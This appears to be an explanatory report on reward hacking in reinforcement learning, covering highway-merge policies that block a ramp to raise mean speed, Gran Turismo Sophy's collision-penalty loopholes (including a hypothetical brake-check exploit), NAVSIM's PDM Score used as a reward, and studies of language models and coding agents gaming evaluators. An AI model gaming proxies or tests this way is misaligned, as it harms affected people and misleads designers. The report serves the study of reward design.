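Under the third proxy, mean speed, small policies learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger policies blocked the ramp by stopping the automated cars on it, so those cars never merged. Cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so the mean speed rose. The mean journey time also rose, because the people in the stopped cars were not moving.

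Mean speed and mean travel time can rise together. In an example with invented numbers, ten cars on the highway and one on the ramp each have 1 km to travel, and the simulation lasts 300 seconds.

| | The ramp car merges | The ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ten highway cars | 25 m/s, 40 s each | 30 m/s, 33.3 s each |
| Ramp car | 20 m/s, 50 s | 0 m/s, 300 s and not yet arrived |
| Mean speed | 24.5 m/s | 27.3 m/s |
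| Mean journey time | 40.9 s | 57.6 s |

Ten highway cars each gain 5 m/s and the ramp car loses 20 m/s, so mean speed across the eleven cars rises by about 2.7 m/s. But the highway cars save about 67 seconds of travel time in total, while the ramp car loses at least 250 seconds.

Stopping raises each highway car's speed by 5 m/s and lowers the merging car's speed by 20 m/s, so it raises the mean only if there are more than four cars on the highway. An agent trained with this reward on a quiet road would merge normally.

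The length of the simulation matters as well. The highway cars' savings cover the first 67 seconds of the ramp car's delay, so stopping lengthens the average journey only if the car is still there after about 117 seconds. If the simulation ended at 100 seconds and counted the wait only up to then, the mean journey time would be 39.4 seconds, slightly better than with the merge. A designer who had chosen the right measure could still get a blocked ramp by cutting the simulation short. (On a real ramp, other cars would soon be queuing behind the stopped one, and the balance would tip sooner.)

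A car built to serve its passenger would be unlikely to make this mistake, since its reward would normally include its own progress. The automated cars here serve the traffic as a whole, and the policy delays their passengers to speed up everybody else. The forced merge in the earlier ramp example was the reverse, because the car gained time by making things worse for the driver behind it. In both cases, the reward omits or undercounts somebody's loss.

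### Mean speed in earlier traffic research

Traffic researchers had already used average speed as a serious measure before this experiment. *Flow* (2017), the paper that introduced the software, evaluated its automated cars by the speed of the whole system and reported gains of at least 40% over human driving when 5 to 10% of the cars were automated. This precedent weakens the possible objection that the experiment was rigged because its designers picked a measure they expected to fail.

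Before the ramp experiment appeared, Cui, Macke and colleagues had found in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (2021) that agents could game this measure. They simulated a merge where 2,000 vehicles an hour were meant to arrive on the highway and 200 on the ramp. All the ramp drivers were human. One highway car in ten was automated, and a central policy controlled up to five of these at a time. They trained the policy on different rewards and counted how many vehicles got through.

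| Reward | Mean speed (m/s) | Vehicles leaving per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None (all human drivers) | 7.27 | 1,558 |
| Mean speed | 19.34 | 1,379 |
| Closeness to a target speed, with a penalty for small gaps | 18.95 | 1,725 |
| Number of vehicles leaving | 16.21 | 1,804 |

Training on mean speed produced the fastest traffic and the lowest throughput, 11% below that of the human drivers. The mean includes only cars that have entered the simulated road. If the automated cars hold up the entrance, the cars already inside have room to accelerate, and the cars waiting to get in do not lower the mean. In the ramp experiment, by contrast, the stopped car lowered the mean slightly.

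The third row shows that a reward based on speed can also work. This reward, the original from a set of Flow test problems, improved both measures on the small merge. On a much longer model of a Michigan highway, agents trained with it never got more vehicles through than human drivers did.

Cui and colleagues recommend rewarding the number of vehicles that leave, because holding cars at the entrance eventually lowers that number. This is a better proxy than mean speed, but it ignores how long each vehicle has waited. A policy could in principle strand a few people on a ramp if that let enough extra cars through on the highway. They also mention a possible objective that would prevent this, minimising the longest delay of any vehicle.

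In a separate experiment, the researchers gave each automated car its own copy of the policy and rewarded it with the mean speed at every step until it left the road. One car stopped and let the merging traffic go past at full speed. Throughput fell to 271 vehicles an hour and mean speed to 1.54 m/s, so the policy failed even by the measure it was trained on. The researchers think training got stuck because a car received no more reward after leaving, so staying on the road brought more reward early on. Adding a bonus of 20 points for leaving raised throughput to 1,745 vehicles an hour.

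### Larger networks and finer control

For the main comparison, Pan and colleagues varied the width and depth of the neural networks, changing the number of adjustable parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. In the cases that went wrong, larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward, and at some size the true reward dropped sharply. They call this drop a *phase transition*, after the sudden changes between solid, liquid and gas. In the merge, it happens at the network size where the policies stop merging and start blocking.

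Size is an imperfect measure of ability, since a larger network can train badly. The researchers therefore tried other measures, and for traffic they varied how finely the policy could control the cars. They kept the network the same size and rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.5 m/s², for example, an acceleration of 0.7 m/s² would be rounded to 0.5. As the steps became smaller, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

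This second result fits the first only loosely. If finer control made the agent better at pursuing the proxy, the proxy reward should have risen. Instead, the agent earned about the same reward as before while driving in a way that was worse for the people in the traffic. Finer control can evidently do harm without visibly raising the proxy reward, so a designer who watches only that reward could miss the harm.

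Tests on a weaker agent give little warning for a similar reason. Suppose a designer trains a series of small networks on mean speed and sees each one merge, with larger networks scoring higher. The designer would have no reason to expect the next network to park on the ramp. Plotting the true reward would not help much, because the designer cannot predict from a flat curve where it will drop, and outside an experiment there is usually no true reward to plot.

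The reason for the abrupt change is unclear, but it may be that there is no gradual route from merging to blocking. A car that merges slowly holds up the highway more than one that merges fast, so in the illustration the mean speed would fall as the ramp car slowed down and recover only once the car gave up merging. A policy that improves in small steps could keep merging for a long time and then switch completely if it found the alternative.

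### A measure that works until an agent pursues it

Pan and colleagues checked how well proxy rewards correlated with true rewards, as a designer might do to catch a bad proxy. They used sets of 30 simulated runs, from both early-stage and fully trained policies. The correlation was usually positive, even where agents went on to exploit the difference between the two rewards. It was negative only for the merge in which mean speed replaced travel time.

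*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports a clear positive correlation between the same two quantities when the automated cars drove according to a model of human behaviour. The results are compatible because people hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so data from human traffic contain almost no examples of the situation in which the two measures disagree. Checking the correlation on recorded traffic before training would therefore have falsely reassured a designer.

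When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy on mean speed, it again blocked the ramp. Their true reward is negative total journey time, so values closer to zero are better. The scores, in thousands, were −2.28 for human-like driving, −57.38 for the policy trained on mean speed, and −0.93 for a policy trained directly on journey time. Total journey time was therefore about 25 times as long under the mean-speed policy as under human-like driving.

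They also tried a remedy that keeps the proxy. During training, the policy loses reward for getting into situations that are rare in human-like driving:

$$\text{maximise}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})}$$

Here μ is how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action in it, and χ² measures how far the trained policy's μ is from that of the human-like policy. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to human-like driving. The best version scored −1.15, achieving more than four-fifths of the improvement gained by training on the true reward. The researchers compared several values of λ and reported the one with the best true reward. A designer without access to the true reward could not choose λ this way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead used people's preferences to correct the proxy itself.

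### Looking for policies that behave strangely

When the true reward is unavailable and the score keeps rising, a designer needs another way to detect problems. Pan and colleagues proposed a task called Polynomaly for developing such detectors. A detector receives a trusted policy, whose driving people have judged acceptable but not optimal, and must identify which policies in an unknown set are problematic. The trusted policies came from small or medium-sized networks, since those had mostly behaved well. One of the researchers labelled the unknown policies by comparing their true rewards, and the team dropped the ambiguous ones.

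The paper's own detectors measure how differently the trusted and unknown policies act. At each step of a run, they calculate the distance between the two policies' action probabilities, using either Jensen-Shannon divergence or Hellinger distance, and then summarise the run by the average or range of those distances. The scores below give the chance, in per cent, that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as stranger than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50.

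| Task | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Merge, speed measured too narrowly | 16 (9) | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Merge, mean speed for journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

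No detector is reliable, since each scores below 60 on at least one task. The detector that does best on the blocked ramp does worst on the other merge with a faulty speed measure, so a designer facing a new fault would not know which one to trust. The samples are also small. The first row compares three acceptable policies with seven problematic ones, which makes 21 pairs, so changing the result for one pair shifts the score by almost five points.

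The two averages do little better than guessing on the blocked ramp. This may be because a parked car and a car cruising at a steady speed both have zero acceleration, so their actions can look similar at most steps even though the results are very different. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar gap in the insulin simulation, where small differences in dosing led to very different blood sugar levels. Their traffic results support the idea less well, because a penalty for unusual actions alone brought the true reward to −1.29, nearly as good as the −1.15 from the penalty that also counted unusual situations.

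A more basic difficulty is that these detectors measure how much a policy differs from a trusted one, not how much harm it does. A policy that had found a much better way to merge would also differ. A designer cannot simply add the detector to the reward either, because, as Pan and colleagues point out, the agent would then learn to get past the detector too.

### Do stronger agents exploit proxies more?

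Later research on this question has largely moved to language models, and its answers differ. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that hacking inevitably results from optimising hard against a proxy that simplifies what people want. This argument is theoretical, not a measurement of how hacking changes with ability.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) comes closer to the traffic result. It studied language models scored by an imperfect automatic evaluator. Only models above a certain size hacked the evaluator, and only if they could also work out, when questioned directly, what it would accept and how to exploit it. This threshold resembles the sudden change at the merge, although it was found in one test environment.

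*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend among agents that write software. The agents could see one set of tests while they worked, and the researchers measured hacking by how much worse the finished programs did on a hidden set. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. The stronger agents, as judged by a general knowledge exam, had smaller gaps between their scores on the two sets, though even the best had one.

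A difference between the two kinds of task may explain the disagreement. A program that does what the customer asked passes both sets of tests, so a stronger programmer can get a full score on the proxy by doing the job properly, while a weaker one has more reason to take shortcuts. On the ramp, doing the job properly means merging, which lowers the mean speed. An agent that gets better at maximising mean speed will eventually stop the car, because no other behaviour earns a higher reward.

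## Racing etiquette in Gran Turismo Sophy

In the highway experiments, the researchers could write down the true reward and swap it for a worse one. Sony AI had no formula for the true reward when it trained Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that races against people in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Sophy had to win without driving unfairly, and in racing, human referees called stewards decide what is unfair.

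Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, explain why the stewards' standard is hard to turn into numbers. Cars touch fairly often, and a small accidental bump is acceptable. The rules on when a driver may get a penalty are ambiguous, and stewards also weigh the context, such as how the contact affects the cars in the moments that follow. A penalised car has to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track.

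### The eight reward terms

The agent learned by trial and error, without human demonstrations. It chose its steering and its throttle or brake ten times a second. Its reward was a weighted sum of eight terms, and the researchers tuned the weights by hand for three tracks. The fastest track was the Circuit de la Sarthe, where the Le Mans race is held.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Metres gained along the track's centre line, counted only while the car is on the course |
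| Off-course penalty | Time with three or more tyres out of bounds, multiplied by the square of the speed (at Sarthe, by the speed) |
| Wall penalty | Time in contact with a wall, multiplied by the square of the speed |
| Tyre-slip penalty | How far the tyres slide away from the direction they point (not used at Sarthe) |
| Passing bonus | Metres gained on each nearby opponent, or lost to it |
| Any-collision penalty | Whether the car touched another car |
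| Rear-end penalty | The square of the difference in velocity when the agent hits a car ahead |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | Whether the agent probably caused the contact (Sarthe only) |

Several reward terms exist to stop the agent from exploiting others. For example, rewarding progress along the centre line encourages cutting corners, because a car that drives across the inside of a bend moves ahead on the centre line without following it. Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) describes an agent that trained without the off-course penalty and learned to cut corners at Sarthe. Its lap was faster, but the game would have added a 28-second penalty.

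The progress reward also gave the agent too little reason to overtake. The agent learned to follow fast opponents, which earned large rewards without risking a collision. The passing bonus fixed this by adding points when the agent passes a car. It also subtracts points when a car passes the agent, so the agent cannot accumulate points by passing the same car repeatedly.

None of the eight terms rewards finishing first. The agent also discounted later rewards, so a reward about 6.6 seconds away counted half as much as an immediate one. In the paper's *Peer Review File* (2021), reviewer J. Christian Gerdes, who has worked on full-scale automated race cars, argued that the passing reward covered too short a period for the agent to learn patience. Wurman and colleagues accept that the agent passed at the first opportunity on a straight, sometimes leaving the opponent enough room to pass back.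 Under Pan and colleagues' classification, this would be an error of scope.

### Detecting contact but not blame

The game gives the agent the same signal whenever its car touches another, whether the agent braked too late or the driver ahead braked unexpectedly early. A steward can tell these cases apart by watching the replay, but no steward reviewed collisions during training.

At first the researchers penalised every collision. According to Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the agent then sometimes braked needlessly around opponents or gave way when they approached. To show the effect more clearly, the team used very large collision penalties to train another agent, which pulled off to the side, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove alone.

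The team therefore tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier on labelled collisions to identify which car, if any, was to blame, but they had too few examples. Instead, they wrote rules by hand, based on the data they had and on conversations with stewards. Every version left loopholes that allowed the agent to hit an opponent without a penalty. Wurman and colleagues report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive.

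Sony AI describes these loopholes only in general terms, but the unsporting-collision rule shows how one can arise. The rule applies on a straight if the agent runs into the back or side of another car. In a curve, it applies to any collision unless an opponent hit the agent from behind. Suppose that this had been the only collision penalty:

1. The agent leads on a straight, with an opponent close behind.
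2. The agent brakes much earlier than it needs to.
3. The opponent cannot stop in time, hits the agent from behind and loses control.
4. The rule finds that the agent hit nobody, so the agent pays no collision penalty.
5. The opponent falls back, and the agent collects the passing bonus for the metres it gains.

The agent loses some progress by braking, so the manoeuvre increases its reward only if the passing bonus exceeds that loss. A steward would probably blame the car that braked. The highway reward from 2026 has a similar gap, since it assigns fault to the vehicle behind.

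More labelled collisions might not have solved the problem, because ordinary races would include few of the collisions that only an agent exploiting the classifier would cause. Data from human traffic did not reveal the flaw in the mean-speed proxy for the same reason.

### A week of changes and a timid race

Just over a week before the first public event, Sony AI tested its latest agents against skilled players at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game. The agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked aggressively when anyone tried to pass. The feedback was that officials would throw the agents out of the real event for poor sportsmanship.

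The main change that week was to stop relying on the fault rules. The new reward had a small penalty for any collision, whoever caused it (the any-collision term in the table), and larger penalties for the clearest offences (the rear-end and unsporting-collision terms). The rear-end penalty was 25 times as large for hitting a car ahead at a relative speed of 10 m/s as for hitting it at 2 m/s. The team also changed the learning algorithm's settings, trained a new batch of agents and tested them to choose the best.

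On 2 July 2021, four copies of the agent raced four of the best Gran Turismo drivers, with points for finishing positions and double points in the last race, at Sarthe. According to the official Gran Turismo timeline, the agents won two of the three races, but the humans won on points, 86 to 70. The humans finished first, second, fifth and seventh at Sarthe, according to Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion*. Those positions were worth 48 of the 78 points available, so the agents had led 40 to 38 before that race.

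The agents were now sometimes too timid. In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers describe one that slowed at Sarthe and moved over to let a human pass. They also found that the agents started poorly and could not use their speed to catch a car 50 to 70 metres ahead. In Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer*, Michael Spranger of Sony AI blamed the defeat on the lack of aggression. Even so, the stewards gave the agents two collision penalties and a warning, and the humans one penalty.

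### Why one collision weight is not enough

A hypothetical example shows why adjusting the size of a single collision penalty was not enough. In one situation, the agent can lunge into a corner to pass, which is worth 10 points, but any collision would be its own fault. In another, it can hold its line while an opponent squeezes it, which is worth 4 points, and any collision would be the opponent's fault. Each choice carries a 30% chance of contact, and backing off scores 0. A fair racer would hold the line but not lunge. However, any single penalty large enough to deter the lunge would also deter holding the line.

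| Collision penalty | Expected return for lunging | Expected return for holding the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for any contact | 7 | 1 |
| 40 for any contact | −2 | −8 |
| 5 for any contact, plus 30 if the agent is probably at fault | −0.5 | 2.5 |

No single penalty works, because it would have to exceed 33.3 points to make lunging unattractive but stay below 13.3 for holding the line to remain worthwhile. The combined penalty in the last row achieves both, provided the fault rule classifies both collisions correctly.

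If the fault rule wrongly excuses the lunge, the agent receives only the small any-collision penalty, and its expected gain is 8.5 points. In this example, the penalty only reduces the gain from exploiting a loophole, although Sony AI credits it with preventing loopholes. A larger penalty would protect better against mistakes in the fault rule but would make the agent more timid. At Sarthe, Wurman and colleagues added the unsporting-collision penalty because raising the any-collision penalty alone had made the agent very timid.

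### How training opponents changed the agent's aggression

The chance of contact also depends on the other car. Suppose the agent earns 6 points for a pass and loses 20 for a collision. If training opponents collide with it in 10% of its attempts, the expected return from passing is 4 points. At 40%, it is −2, and the agent learns to stay behind. It may then stay behind a careful human too, since it observes other cars' positions, velocities and accelerations but not their drivers' intentions.

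Sony AI tested this effect by training five agents against each of three kinds of opponents. The agents then raced in teams of four at Sarthe against the agent from the October 2021 event.

| Training opponents | Result |
|---|---|
| The game's built-in drivers only | Middling scores and many collisions |
| Earlier agents prone to causing accidents | Avoided other cars and were not very competitive |
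| Built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents | Best scores and fewest questionable collisions |

The test is good evidence that training opponents can change how aggressively an agent drives, but it favours the third group, whose training opponents most resembled the well-behaved agent it then raced. Wurman and colleagues say the first group learned to be too aggressive, while Sony AI says the group's opponents were too alike for the agents to learn how to drive around anyone else. The collision count cannot show whether an agent was reckless or merely clumsy, and it is only a rough guide to what stewards would penalise.

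Training the agent only against copies of itself caused a similar problem. A human may brake for a difficult corner slightly earlier than the agent would, and the agent has not learned to allow for this. It then hits the human's car from behind and gets a penalty for a collision that began with the human's imprecise driving.

### What changed before the October rematch

On 21 October 2021 the agents raced the same four drivers on the same tracks and won by 104 points to 52, taking first and second place in every race. Wurman and colleagues had changed the reward only slightly since July, but they had changed much else.

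The training opponents were better. The neural networks were larger, with four hidden layers instead of the two in July's time-trial network. A single policy now handled driving both alone and in traffic, where each agent in July had used separate policies. The researchers also adjusted the practice situations to address the weaknesses they had seen, including the timid driving. No experiment isolates how much each change contributed to the better result.

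When the researchers retrained the October version without parts of the collision penalties, it became notably more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers judged the results much too unsportsmanlike. But Sony AI gives two reasons besides the reward why the final agent could compete despite a penalty for every collision. It had become better at driving close to other cars, and it had trained against better opponents.

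People also chose which policies raced. Training produced thousands of them, and their skills varied even after overall performance had stopped improving. Software first filtered them by lap times, collisions and how often they left the course. A committee then studied test results and videos, ran tournaments between the remaining candidates, and considered feedback from test drivers who had raced them. The stewards' standard therefore shaped the final agent partly through selection. This was especially useful for blocking, since no term in the reward penalises a block that avoids contact, and the passing bonus encourages the agent to defend its position.

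The team used a special policy for the first 2,100 metres of the race at Sarthe because eight cars entered the first chicane close together. It had first tried many reward variations, the same trial-and-error design that the audit found elsewhere. The leading agent still collided with a human in that chicane and fell to last place, but it recovered to win.

The October agents won by a larger margin, but they do not seem to have raced more cleanly. At Sarthe alone, the stewards gave them two penalties for excessive contact, as many as in the whole July event. The humans received one penalty and two warnings. These numbers are too small to establish a trend.

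### Later versions, to 2026

Sony released the agent to players of Gran Turismo 7 in February 2023, and the new audience changed what the developers wanted from it. In the exhibition races it had sometimes put two tyres on the grass, which the game allows but a real race car could not easily do. Polyphony Digital wanted the agent to demonstrate good racing style, so the team changed it to stay between the lines more. Peter Wurman, who led the project, told Digital Trends that the team again needed feedback from test drivers, because races against other agents do not show whether an agent is ready for the variety of human driving.

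Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) calls sportsmanship the project's hardest problem. It reports that the agent became a permanent part of the game in November 2023, that version 2.1 brought it to well over 500 cars in March 2025, and that version 3.0 followed in December 2025. The company says it trained version 2.1 to show more sportsmanship, but gives no penalty counts or other measurements for comparison with 2021.

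In research from 2025, language models wrote reward functions from short instructions, such as to drive fast, stay on the track and avoid collisions. The resulting agents were competitive with Gran Turismo Sophy. GTPlanet's *ChatGPT Could Teach the Next Gran Turismo Sophy How to Race* (2026) suggests that this method could eventually replace weeks of expert tuning. It could save a lot of work on goals that people can state in a sentence, but an instruction to avoid collisions doesn't specify who is to blame for one, a question that Sony AI's rules also failed to settle.

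Another agent from 2025 raced using camera images and motion sensors. On one track it outperformed the original, which represented each opponent as a point and could not perceive which way that opponent's car was facing. The original agent's inputs may therefore have caused part of its difficulty with close racing in 2021.

### What differs on public roads

Gerdes warned that going from a racing game to a real vehicle is a big step, citing differences such as changing tyre and brake temperatures. Social differences matter at least as much for designing the reward.

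Some contact is acceptable in racing, so a small penalty for any collision makes sense. On a public road, even a light touch is a crash, so the penalty would have to be far larger. A larger penalty would bring back the problem of an agent that prefers not to move, although in the game the agent stopped being timid partly because it became more skilled.

Road driving also has no stewards. Police and insurers may decide who was at fault after a crash, but nobody reviews every merge that forces another driver to brake. Sony AI could ask stewards what they would penalise and discard policies that test drivers disliked. A road car's designer can recruit test drivers too, but they have no comparable authority to decide what other road users should have to accept.

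Finally, the agent's opponents in 2021 were a few experts who had agreed to race. A road car meets strangers whose skills and habits vary widely, and most of them are not competing with it. Even the passing bonus would be wrong on the road. It deducts points whenever a nearby car gains ground, which gives the agent a reason to defend its position in a race. On a highway, the same penalty would give it a reason to close the gap that a merging driver needs.

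## A planning benchmark's score used as a training reward

Race stewards judged Gran Turismo Sophy after watching drivers respond to one another, but researchers who build planners for road cars usually have only an automatic score. NAVSIM, a public benchmark from 2024, grades short driving plans with a formula called the PDM Score. Its developers meant the score for comparing planners, but other researchers have since used it as a reward in reinforcement learning. Omissions from the formula that hardly affect a ranking can then matter a great deal, because training reinforces any plan that scores well, including plans the developers never considered.

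### How NAVSIM grades a plan

Each test starts from a moment in a recording of real driving. The planner receives camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It then commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator drives the car along this path while all the other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, combines five terms into a score between 0 and 1:

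$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the terms as follows.

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for hitting an object such as a traffic cone, otherwise 1 |
| DAC, drivable area compliance | 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 |
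| EP, ego progress | Distance gained along the route, as a share of what a reference planner could safely gain |
| TTC, time to collision | 0 if the car, keeping its speed and heading, would ever be within 0.9 seconds of a collision, otherwise 1 |
| C, comfort | 1 if acceleration and similar quantities stay within set limits, otherwise 0 |

The reference planner, PDM-Closed, simulates several candidate paths and chooses between them with a score of the same kind. (PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model.)

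A plan that hits a pedestrian scores 0, however fast and smooth it is, while a car that stands still safely scores at least 7/12, or about 0.58. The formula therefore ranks standing still safely above crashing, unlike most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues audited.

### A queue that never opens

Suppose that a car on a ramp needs to merge into dense traffic, and the reference planner finds 10 metres of safe progress. One plan creeps forward 4 metres and waits. Another closes the gap in the lane and advances the full 10 metres, but comes within 0.9 seconds of hitting the car in front. None of the plans below causes a collision or leaves the drivable area.

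| Plan | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort | PDM Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creep and wait | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Close the gap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Stand still | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |

If a better gap is about to appear, most people would agree with the score and wait. In a queue that never opens, they would probably come to prefer closing the gap over staying on the ramp. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases. A plan that fails the time-to-collision test can earn at most 0.58, the same as a stationary car, so a waiting car that makes any progress at all scores higher. Each four-second plan is also scored separately, so the penalty for waiting does not build up. Pan and colleagues' term for this kind of error is an error of scope.

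If the reference planner cannot find a way to advance at least 5 metres, the benchmark discards low progress scores. This is fair to a car stuck behind a stationary queue, but it also means a car waiting at a completely blocked merge may lose no points by staying there.

The formula penalizes crashes too lightly relative to small safety margins. Failing the time-to-collision test lowers the score by up to 0.42 points and a crash lowers it by up to 1, so the maximum penalty for a crash is only 2.4 times that for a near miss. Suppose a bold plan earns full marks four times out of five and hits another car the fifth time. Its expected score is 0.80, higher than the 0.75 for waiting, although few people would accept a 20% chance of a crash to gain 6 metres.

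### Traffic that cannot respond

Merging into dense traffic depends heavily on how drivers respond to each other, but replayed traffic doesn't respond to the car. If the car moves over, the driver behind neither yields nor brakes, so the score cannot reflect that the car has obstructed anyone.

Replay also produces collisions that real drivers would avoid, so Dauner and colleagues count only those they classify as the planner's fault. The car is at fault if it hits something stationary, hits anything with its front, or touches another road user with its side while in an intersection or straddling lanes. It is not at fault when another car runs into its back. The time-to-collision test also ignores some collisions, such as those with objects behind the car.

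These rules can reverse the ranking of a negotiated and a forced merge. In the constructed cases below, both plans make full progress and are comfortable.

| Plan | Likely response of a real driver | Replayed response | PDM Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge over until the neighbour makes room | Slows down and yields | Keeps going and touches the side of the straddling car | 0 |
| Cut in just ahead of a faster car | Brakes hard | Runs into the back of the car | 1 |

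*NAVSIM* acknowledges that its fault rule gives little weight to the scene behind the car. It suggests this may be part of the reason one planner that used only forward-facing cameras scored 83.8 out of 100, almost as much as the 84.0 of the best planners with more sensors.

### Why the developers chose replay

A planner that could revise its path during the test would need camera images from places where the recording car never went. In 2024, the tools for producing such images were either too slow or produced images too unlike those from real cameras. Earlier benchmarks avoided the problem by measuring the average distance between the plan and the human driver's path. But several paths may be safe, and this measure penalises all but one of them. Replay lets researchers test planners on real images and still measure collisions and progress.

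To check the compromise, the developers graded 151 planners with the PDM Score and with a longer simulation in which each planner could keep revising its path. The PDM Score agreed with the longer simulation's results much better than a distance-based score did. The agreement hardly changed when they replaced the replayed cars in that simulation with cars that reacted.

This is good evidence that the score can rank planners, but weaker evidence that it would make a good reward. The 114 learned planners in the comparison had imitated recorded drivers, so none had been trained to exploit the formula. In the ramp experiments, mean speed also agreed with journey time as long as the cars drove like people. The reacting cars are also a limited test of interaction, because the Intelligent Driver Model that controls them only follows the car in front. The developers warn that a high PDM Score does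 not guarantee good driving when the traffic reacts, and they recommend using an interactive simulator as well.

### MTDrive's training on the score

In *MTDrive*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model that plans in several attempts, starting from a general image-and-text model with about seven billion parameters. The model takes the front camera image, the navigation instruction and the car's last two seconds of movement, and outputs eight points for the car to pass through over the next four seconds. A program then returns written feedback on which points leave the drivable area, cause a collision or come too close to another vehicle. The model can use this feedback to revise its plan, making up to six attempts in total.

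It first learned from recorded human paths and examples of corrections. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to 13,000 scenes, favouring those where the first attempt had gone wrong. Each attempt *j* earned the reward

$$r_j=0.8\,p_j+0.2\,f_j$$

where *p* is the PDM Score and *f* checks that the model has written the path in the required format. For two correctly written plans, only the PDM Score can make a difference. In the ramp illustration, waiting would earn 0.80 and closing the gap 0.67.

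The training method generates eight sequences of attempts for the same scene and makes the better-scoring sequences more likely. Usually, each sequence gets a single reward, so a bad first attempt earns the same reward as a good last one. Li and colleagues rewarded each attempt separately, which raised the final score from 94.2 to 96.2 out of 100.

| Planner | Collisions avoided | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDM Score |
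|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTDrive before reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 81.8 | 88.1 |
| MTDrive, given other cars' true future positions | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
| MTDrive, assuming other cars keep a constant velocity | 97.5 | 98.2 | 91.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| Human drivers in the recordings | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The model's score of 96.2 is higher than the human score, but the model got it by revising its plans with knowledge of where every other car would go. No car on the road has this knowledge, and Li and colleagues present 96.2 as an upper bound, with 91.1 as the realistic figure.

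Both versions made more progress than the human drivers. The feedback between attempts included nothing about progress, so Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the reward alone. This is clear evidence that the training increased what the formula measures.

It is much less clear whether the plans are better than the human ones, because the benchmark's developers selected scenes by the human driver's score. To remove faulty recordings, they dropped every scene in which that score was below 0.8. A driver who crashed, left the drivable area or failed the time-to-collision test would always have scored below that, so the three perfect human scores in the table are a result of the selection. Almost all of the 5.2 points that the human drivers lost came from progress (12.5 × 5/12 = 5.2), so a planner can beat them only by getting further along the road in four seconds.

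The same filter can remove scenes in which the human driver waited. A driver with full marks on everything else needs a progress score of at least 0.52 to reach 0.8. The waiting plan in the ramp illustration scores 0.75, so the benchmark would have excluded the scene if a human had driven that way. The benchmark therefore contains few examples of people giving up much of the available progress, unless the reference planner was stuck too.

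Some of the remaining drivers may have held back to let somebody in, and others may have been in no hurry. The score counts both as lost progress. Li and colleagues neither tested their plans in traffic that reacts nor asked people to judge them, so their results cannot show whether the extra progress came at other drivers' expense. They still suggest that the method could label training data in place of human drivers, because it scores higher. Planners trained on those labels would inherit the score's omissions.

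One of their examples shows how replay can affect a plan. A car approaches quickly from behind, and after three attempts the model avoids a collision by speeding up. A real driver would probably have braked, but the replayed one could not. (It is odd that the feedback flagged this danger at all, since the published rules excuse a car hit from behind.)

Planners other than MTDrive also use the score in training. The winners of the benchmark's 2024 competition trained a planner to predict the separate terms of the score and used the predictions to choose a path. *FlowR2A* (2026) also builds its training rewards from the PDM Score. *S2Planner* (2026) and *ReactDrive* (2026) use the original formula and weights for evaluation, and *S2Planner* cautions that the formula measures a plan against a fixed future in which nothing reacts to the car.

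### What the later version changed

The project released NAVSIM 2.0 in February 2025, according to a copy of its changelog on Ecosyste.ms. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes the new design, in which other vehicles now react to the car by following the Intelligent Driver Model, while pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements.

The test also has two stages of four seconds each, to check whether a planner can recover from its own errors. In the second stage, the planner must plan again from several nearby positions, using artificial camera images that the developers prepared in advance. The positions closest to where its first path ended count most, and the benchmark multiplies the results of the two stages. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with a full interactive simulation, compared with 0.83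 for a single stage.

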